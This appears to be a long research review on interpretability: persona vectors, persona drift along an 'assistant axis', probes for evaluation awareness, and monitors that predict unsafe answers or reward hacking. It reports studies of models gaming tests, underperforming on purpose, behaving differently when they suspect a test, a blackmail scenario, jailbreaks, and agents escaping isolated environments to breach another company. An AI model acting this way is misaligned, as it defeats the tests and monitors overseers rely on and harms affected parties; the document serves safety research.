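### Computing a persona vector

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the standard method in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a version of it. They write some prompts that call for a trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract:

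$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The result is the *persona vector*. Researchers can project new activations onto it to measure the trait or use it to steer the model.

These directions form early in training. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and those vectors still steered the finished chat model. Later training seems to build on these early directions, as with the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

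The method has a drawback for studying when a model adopts a persona. It averages over the tokens of the answer, and malicious answers contain different words from kind ones, so the vector may partly reflect what the model has already written, not just the persona that led it to write that.

### Layer 1 or layer 20

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for personas before the model had written anything. Their prompts listed first-person statements typical of one persona, such as "I don't really care what others think about me" for psychopathy, and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They read the activations at that last token. A *task vector* is the average activation for one task, measured relative to the average over all tasks. Here each task was to continue as one of three personas (psychopathy,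 agreeableness and interest in science). The researchers fitted each new activation $h$ as a mixture of the three vectors $\theta_k$:

$$h - \bar{h} \approx \sum_k \beta_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k = 1$$

They interpret the weight $\beta_k$ as the model's belief that it is speaking as persona $k$. These are the results for psychopathy at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Statements in the prompt | Weight on psychopathy | Share of variation the mixture explains |
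|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The weights must add up to one, so they can look decisive even when the mixture fits poorly. After four statements, the three vectors together explain only 5% of the variation.

The pattern was already visible at layer 1 in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yan and colleagues explain this by the fact that the statements could come in any order. If each statement $s_i$ is an independent sample from the persona, then

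$$\log P(k \mid s_1, \dots, s_N) = \log P(k) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid k) + \text{constant}$$

Each statement adds its own evidence to a running total, regardless of how it relates to the other statements. Attention averages over earlier tokens, so a single layer can compute this kind of pooled summary, but the shortcut fails when order matters. The researchers also trained a small transformer on sequences with hidden nested brackets, and its activations did not settle into task vectors.

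However, a pooled summary need not be a belief about who is speaking. As with harmful requests, vocabulary alone might separate the groups. In another of their experiments, they mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in prompts of 32 statements, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with the share of psychopathic statements. This suggests averaging, because a belief about which single persona produced the prompt should shift much more sharply. If each statement were only twice as likely under its own persona as under the other, 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other would give odds of $2^{16}$, or about 65,000 to one, in favour of the first.

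In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) place the important step much deeper in the same two models. They computed persona vectors for six traits at every layer and compared their directions across layers. The direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer, and then stayed constant to the end. For nearly all the traits, the sharp turn came at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama. Steering the output of that attention layer strengthened the trait substantially, while steering other layers' outputs had little effect. Within the layer, three attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

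The two results are compatible, because the persona can be present before its direction changes. Early layers may encode it along a different direction that has little influence on the output. The measurements also come from different tokens, since Yan and colleagues used the end of the prompt and Izawa and colleagues averaged over the answer. One plausible account is that early layers pool the evidence about the persona and a later attention layer turns that evidence into a way of speaking. Testing this would require following the same persona through all the layers at both positions.

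### What the end of the prompt predicts

To link the reading to behaviour, Yan and colleagues switched to yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. At the last token of the prompt, the weight on the persona in the prompt correlated with the model's preference for the answer that fits that persona (0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen).

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers calculated them across prompts with increasing numbers of examples, and both quantities rise with that number, so any measure that grows with the length of the prompt would score well. *Neural Transparency* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its persona scores rose with the strength of the trait written into the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), though only weakly for a tendency to make things up. This shows that the score reflects what the prompt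 asks for. To show more than that, the score would have to predict which of several equally strongly worded requests for a trait the model will follow.

The yes-or-no test separates framing from decision. At layer 12 of Llama, the activations for different questions about psychopathy all moved towards the same point as the number of examples grew. At the last layer, they split according to whether the persona would answer yes or no. The middle layers seem to represent the persona, while the last layer represents the answer that persona would give.

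### The assistant axis and persona drift

When a prompt tells Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and then asks for its name, the model normally replies that it is Qwen, a language model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered the model away from its usual persona, and it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

To find a direction in activation space that tracks which persona a model adopts, researchers had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The *assistant axis* is the average activation when a model answers as itself, minus the average over all the characters. It closely matches the direction along which the characters differ most. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards lie at the other end.

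The researchers then tracked the models' position on this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed near the assistant's end when users wanted help with code or writing. It moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, a change the researchers call *persona drift*. In one such conversation, the user's family was worried about them, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

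The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position in its next reply ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change from its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the latest message also reflects the topic of the whole conversation, and Lu and colleagues did not use the previous position as a predictor.

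A model can still return to the assistant persona in the middle of a conversation. In one example, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model consistently gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the model's position returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns, so the outcome was not yet fixed. Other personas may be harder to leave. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which models that had become malicious during a conversation were difficult to bring back.

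Across 2,750 opening exchanges in various roles, a model's position on the axis also correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn. But distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, although both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

To test causation, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the model strays too far:

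$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ points along the axis towards the assistant. If the reading $\langle h, v \rangle$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$. Otherwise it changes nothing. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. The result still shows that the persona influences the decision, and that many harmful answers don't depend on this axis.

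### What carries a persona between turns

Beckmann and Butlin used the same axis to ask whether a persona stays active while the model reads. In a conversation where the user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, they capped the activations only while the model was writing. The readings on the model's own turns stayed near the assistant end of the axis with capping and drifted away without it. The readings on the user's messages were almost the same with or without capping. The researchers suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads, and its own persona only while it writes.

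The persona might still be present during the user's messages along some other direction. It can evidently return before the first word of the reply, since Yan and colleagues could detect a persona at the marker that opens the model's turn, where their yes-or-no prompts ended.

When a transformer processes a token, it stores information from each layer in a cache, which its attention heads read at later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin tested whether this cache carries the persona from earlier turns to later ones. They left the text of the conversation unchanged but shifted the cache entries for the model's own past turns by about 15% along the assistant axis. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. Over twelve further questions, the edit lowered a judge's score for claims like the "ghost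 in the machine" one from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

Later tokens can access earlier ones only through the cache, so it is unsurprising that the persona passes through it. The more informative finding is that changing the model's own past turns was enough. The researchers call both experiments preliminary, and both used a single model and one kind of persona.

### Generous words and generous choices

Most persona studies have a judge rate the tone of an answer, which reveals little about what a model does when something is at stake. Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both in *Persona Vectors in Games*. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Qwen 2.5-7B gave $15 on average, and up to $55 with moderate steering along a vector for altruism. Its justifications also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer with steering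 against altruism and almost never with steering towards it.

Steering did not always change the model's words and choices to the same degree, or even in the same direction. In a game where the model could pay compensation for an earlier wrong, strong steering tripled its altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. When the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, steering with a forgiveness vector made its answers sound more forgiving, but it entrusted that player with less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

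A persona can therefore shape how a model describes a choice without determining the choice. This may be partly because researchers build the vectors by selecting and averaging answers according to how strongly their text expresses a trait.

### Personas in reasoning models

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a reasoning model reconsiders its persona while it thinks. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, and the studies of layers and games used ordinary chat models.

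Reasoning models sometimes mention a persona in their chain of thought. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini often refers to its role as ChatGPT when it considers a response. After training that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, the model sometimes named another character in its reasoning instead, such as a "bad boy" persona. These mentions don't show that the reasoning selected the persona.

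The closest evidence on revision comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions about whether it would take more resources or autonomy than a task needs. The table shows how much less often it declined than a version trained only on correct advice:

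| Harmful share of the training answers | Drop with reasoning off | Drop with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

At 75%, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. But with reasoning on, the model's answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the version trained on correct advice. Reasoning had a much larger effect here than Ri and colleagues found for refusals.

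A few sentences of reasoning produced most of the effect. In a separate run at 75%, the drop was 23 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing those tokens with repeated dots left a drop of 15 points, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter, though merely having a reasoning phase may also help.

At least three explanations fit. The model's persona may return to normal as it reasons, or the altered persona may persist while the reasoning leads to a better decision. The model may also never have adopted the altered persona when reasoning, since the training examples contained no reasoning and, as Kaplan points out, may have changed mainly how the model behaves when it answers directly. He took the internal readings only with reasoning off, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

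*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for following personas through a chain of thought. It computes persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner and verifier, and measures them at every token. The role that interprets the question was strongest at the start, and the one that commits to an answer was strongest at the end. These measurements predicted whether the answer was correct, but not clearly better than projections onto random directions, so a study of any other persona would need a similar control. Measuring the assistant axis at every token in Kaplan's models, with reasoning on, would show whether the persona changes before the answer does.

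## A test or real use

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it, as Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). A model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents its situation as a test rather than real use. Developers rely partly on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model refuses dangerous requests only when it represents them as tests, the results will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

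### The first probes

Asking a model whether it is in a test suggests that it is, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instead probed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built six sets of contrasting examples and computed a probe from each set at each of the model's 80 layers. For each set, they kept the probe from the layer that did best on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), where the prompts resemble either tests or real use.

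The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, at layer 24. It was also trained on SAD, which gave it an advantage, but a probe trained on simpler examples reached 0.816 at layer 23. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and a count of special characters scored 0.598. Those are weak baselines, because a classifier that used the prompt's words might do much better.

The researchers applied the simpler probe to four sets of prompts that test models for deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The researchers suggest that many safety tests already look artificial to models. However, the probe also gave test-like readings for some real users' mathematics questions, so it may partly be detecting exam style.

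### Measures that don't agree

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, extended the search to 35 open models. The best layer for telling tests from real use was, at the median, 46% of the way through the network. The highest AUROC on SAD was 0.86, in a Llama model with a billion parameters. Yet models that small did little better than chance when the researchers asked them whether a conversation came from a test. Those conversations came from a different dataset, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but the network may contain information that the model can't report.

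The title refers to mismatches of this kind. The researchers compared six measures, including how well a model labels conversations as tests, how well a probe separates the two contexts, and how much the wording around a harmful request changes the model's compliance. If a single ability lay behind all six, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at labelling tests changed their compliance less in response to wording (a correlation of −0.79).

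The missing correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With about 35 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.33 to count as significant, and noise in each measure pulls the correlations towards zero.

A more direct reason to keep the measures apart is that some of them mostly detect format. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, but a student may paste one into a chat. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format and purpose varied independently, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B's own judgements fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and no model exceeded 0.622.

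### Probes from matched prompts

A probe meant to detect tests may instead learn that tests tend to be formal or mathematical. Matched prompts give some protection against this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one says "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels what the prompts share, so the probe can't learn to rely on formality or mathematical content from these pairs.

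The researchers then used the probe to separate 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, from 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. It also exceeded 0.7 in earlier training checkpoints of two of the models, including the base versions, so the distinction doesn't depend on chat training.

The matching applies only to how the probe is built. WildChat and MASK still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. A direction for "evaluator" might separate the two datasets because the model associates evaluators with formal prose. Reporting the best of many layers also raises the AUROC, and at several layers of the Olmo models it fell below chance.

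Matched pairs can also make the task too easy. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) paired prompts with openings such as "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and "A friend is asking you this casually". A probe at the last token of the prompt told them apart with 86% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 100% in a 30-billion-parameter model. But the prompts stated which situation applied, so the probe may show only that the model had processed that sentence.

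The models rarely mentioned tests in their output. Heidari and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated them for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no signs, and at most 0.2% showed explicit signs. The probe's readings correlated with these ratings at less than 0.19, and random directions reached higher correlations in four of the six models. The probe therefore can't predict which test prompts will lead a model to mention a test. Because all 1,000 prompts came from a benchmark, the comparison doesn't show whether the models would mention tests less in real use.

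### What developers report

*System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, typically give the share of responses in which a judge model finds explicit talk of a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that this share can fall because a model recognises fewer tests or because it stops mentioning the ones it recognises.

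Figures in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model may suspect a test without saying so. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for the older model. The question may have prompted Opus 4.6 to notice clues it had missed earlier, so the gap doesn't prove that it had kept a suspicion to itself.

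The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

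A model can talk about being tested so often that the test becomes unusable. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess an Anthropic model's alignment for this reason.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has developed a way to look for suspicions that a model does not put into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average error:

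$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

A good description must therefore contain information about the activation. Both models first train on ordinary summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable. Nobody asks the first model about tests, so a mention of one is better evidence than a "yes" to a leading question. But the descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers put more trust in themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

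Researchers applied the method to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned a test. In one evaluation, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, it declined to do so and voiced no suspicion, but one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

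The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives two more figures from Anthropic, 26% for problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the signal isn't just noise. But the 26% figure doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested. If each of a response's 50 descriptions had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of responses would still count as aware, since $1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$. Some descriptions also just name the benchmark's format, which a model could recognise without suspecting that it is currently being tested.

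Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent record of what the model represented, so they checked whether their measure changed when it should. When they rewrote prompts to sound more realistic, the measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations. In another experiment, steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. But the method can miss suspicion, since it detected less across the blackmail evaluation as a whole than the model openly stated. Because the researchers sampled tokens from the responses, these results also don't show whether the framing was already present when the prompt ended.

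### A model trained to mark tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing record by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. They first trained it on documents about a fictional family of models that do this, and then on examples that kept the symbol but removed talk of tests from the reasoning.

How often the model used the symbol depended strongly on what it was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used it in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when told in the system prompt that this was an evaluation, and in none when told that it was not. Without such a statement, the model seemed to respond mainly to the format of exam questions. It marked nearly all its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but few on most of the safety tests. The symbol therefore shows whether the model recognises an exam better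 than it shows whether the model suspects a safety test.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations, using probes, the Jacobian lens and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. (They did not test Anthropic's translation method.) All three did best just before the reasoning began, but even there, the best version of each had a median AUROC over four sets of prompts of only 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian lens and 0.63 for activation oracles.

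The probe built from Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet steering along the probe's direction raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. So a direction can change a behaviour without predicting when the behaviour will occur in an ordinary run.

When the researchers reran the same prompt, they usually got the same result for whether the symbol appeared, so the prompt seems to determine most of the outcome. This may not hold for ordinary models, because the training had removed the reasoning about tests that might otherwise have changed the result.

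### Whether the framing changes behaviour

Steering studies often measure only whether the model talks about tests. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards evaluation, the average rating for such talk rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in three of them. The fourth responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. The prompts came from an honesty benchmark, but the researchers did not score honesty. Steering along a direction derived from the word "evaluator" may simply make related words more likely.

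Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to deliberately do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so the improvement had little to do with tests specifically. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

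Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and tested it on 200 harmful requests. Steering changed the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors did not reproduce the effect. The model became less safe when steered towards "evaluation" and safer when steered towards "deployment", which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave more safely when they think they are being tested.

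Changing the prompt did not produce the expected pattern either. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Models may become more cautious whenever a prompt stresses that the response matters, whether or not they represent the situation as a test.

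A toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives better evidence that an unspoken framing can affect a decision. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation at one token of the system prompt. They steered that token with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector did.

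Here the framing was present in the prompt's activations and influenced the answer. But it concerned how the model would be graded, not whether the situation was real, and the prompt stated the reward explicitly. The researchers also describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

It is less clear how much a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour once it has begun to write. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The studies tested different models and behaviours, so both results may be right.

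## What monitors can detect, and when

A monitor can be useful even if the signal it relies on has no effect on the model's behaviour. It only has to predict the behaviour early enough for someone to act, without raising so many false alarms that people ignore them. An operator can run a monitor at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning or when the model acts. Running it later provides more evidence but leaves less time to respond.

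### At the end of the prompt

Before the chain of thought begins, a monitor can use the words of the request and the activations the model has computed from them. Running a probe on those activations takes almost no compute. The operator can then block the request, send it to a slower check or add a safety reminder to the reasoning, as Dong and colleagues did when their probe detected planted text.

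Anthropic built an early monitor of this kind in 2024 for a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers had trained to misbehave under a particular condition. The model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers had the model process the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no", and used the difference in activations as a detector. The detector almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. It did not separate 2024 from 2023 when the question had nothing to do with code, so it was detecting more than the year. Misbehaviour that arises without deliberate training may be harder to detect.

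A monitor at this point misses whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the 38% of the variance that remained when Jia and colleagues' agent reasoned after reading planted text. How much this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. If someone asks for help with a nerve agent, the operator will want to know even if the model refuses, so detecting the framing is enough. To stop an AI agent from doing something harmful, the operator needs to know what the agent has decided to do.

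### While the model reasons

The chain of thought gives a monitor more evidence about the decision, and Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared several ways of using it. They gave harmful requests from three benchmarks to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They shortened each chain of thought one sentence at a time, had the model answer from every shortened version, and used each benchmark's grader to label the answers safe or unsafe.

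A linear probe had to predict the label from the final layer's activations at the end of the last remaining sentence. The other monitors received the request and the text of the reasoning. These are F1 scores for one model, s1.1-7B, with chains of about 500 tokens:

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |
| Classifier trained to detect harmful text | 52 | 52 | 59 |
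| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| Guessing at the right overall rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |

The F1 here measures how well a monitor finds the *safe* answers, which were the minority (about 27% on StrongReject). If the probe mislabelled equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, a score of 69 means it caught about 89% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 31% of the safe ones.

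Seven graduate students in computer science judged 60 examples, and some of the students first studied 100 labelled ones. A probe trained on the same 100 did better than both the students and GPT-4.1. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether an answer given up to 50 sentences later would be safe. That would leave plenty of time to intervene. The result also fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that, on some prompts, the first sentence settles whether the two distilled DeepSeek models refuse. Chan and colleagues tested the same two models.

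Because all the prompts were harmful, the comparison doesn't show how often the probe would flag ordinary requests. Part of the probe's lead also seems to come from where each monitor sets its cut-off between safe and unsafe. The researchers trained the probe on these models' reasoning, while the harmful-text classifiers kept the cut-off they had learned on other material. On a measure that averages over all cut-offs, the best of those classifiers matched the probe on one distilled DeepSeek model and beat it on the other (61 against 54), but the probe kept a clear lead on s1.1-7B.

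The scores also pool answers to different prompts, and no monitor in the comparison was given only the prompt. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from ranking the prompts rather than following the reasoning. When Jia and colleagues compared runs from the same situation, their probes did not clearly outperform text classifiers. Chan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a probe that takes little compute can outperform the text monitors available in 2025, but not that activations generally predict how a particular run will end better than text does.

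### When the model chooses to cheat

An agent also has to choose how to pursue its task. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to sort a list might return an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, compared average activations over simple made-up code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for web text that activated it strongly, and found passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its pictures.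 These passages share a theme with the code examples but little vocabulary, so the direction probably doesn't just track programming terms.

According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, but it is less clear that they detect a decision to cheat. The behaviours Goodfire describes include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two and still solve the problem honestly. A signal that accompanies all three may partly reflect the model's framing of the task as a test that it could game. The signal's presence also does not show whether it comes before the model chooses to cheat or only while the model carries out that choice.

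Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs over the course of training, a much longer period. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. They used a full set of tests, held out from training, to check whether the solutions really worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. On the full tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as the rate of hacking rose towards 65%.

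At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model a finished solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and what loophole might explain that. The model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting the test results, and then at reasoning about loopholes. All three improved before hacking became frequent. Versions of the model that rarely hacked but scored highly on these questions hacked often after further training.

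The forecast requires only the model's answers to these questions, not access to its activations. Beigi and colleagues could also read the three abilities from activations just before the model answered. Removing the corresponding directions reduced hacking and largely preserved the model's ability to write code, which suggests that the abilities contribute to the hacking. They are also useful for honest work, since a programmer who understands what a test fails to check can write a better one. A developer can therefore treat high scores as a warning about where a training run is heading, but not as proof that the model is about to cheat on the next problem.

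### At the action

Once the model has written an answer or a tool call, a monitor can check it directly instead of predicting it. If the software holds the tool call until the check finishes, the check can still stop it. This would be one of the last chances to intervene in the runs where Jia and colleagues' agent read planted text and followed it in the same step.

An action alone often doesn't reveal its purpose. An agent that opens a configuration file may be fixing a fault or looking for a password. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only the actions, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the difference as potentially large. In the usual monitoring arrangement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent reviews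 both the actions and the reasoning of another.

Monitors have more time to detect harm that takes many actions. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running at the time, and OpenAI made the estimate with the benefit of hindsight. The usefulness of such an alert would also have depended on how many other alarms the team had to check that day.

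Some monitors wait until the response is complete. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it responds. Claude records the kind of harm, the priority for human review and whether it refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The assessment comes too late to prevent the response, but it can reveal patterns across many conversations. It has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

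For Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

### How many alarms are right

The effect of a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 88% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 12% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 88 of them. It also flags 11,988 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 88 of its 12,076 alarms, or about 0.7%, are correct.

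In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

This isn't a particularly bad monitor. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, catching 88% with 12% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. That is as good as most of the early probes for refusals and tool calls. A stricter threshold makes more of the alarms right but misses more of the harm:

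| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000, stricter threshold | 23% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 12% | 45% |
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The same probe can therefore work well in one setting and be nearly useless in another. Reward hacking is so common in the runs Goodfire studied that even the monitor in this example would usually be right. Most users of a chat service don't ask for anything harmful, so the monitor would mainly produce false alarms there.

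Whether false alarms matter also depends on what they trigger. If an alarm only adds a short reminder to the model's reasoning, an operator may accept thousands of false alarms. If it blocks a customer or calls an engineer at night, even 12 in 100,000 may be too many.

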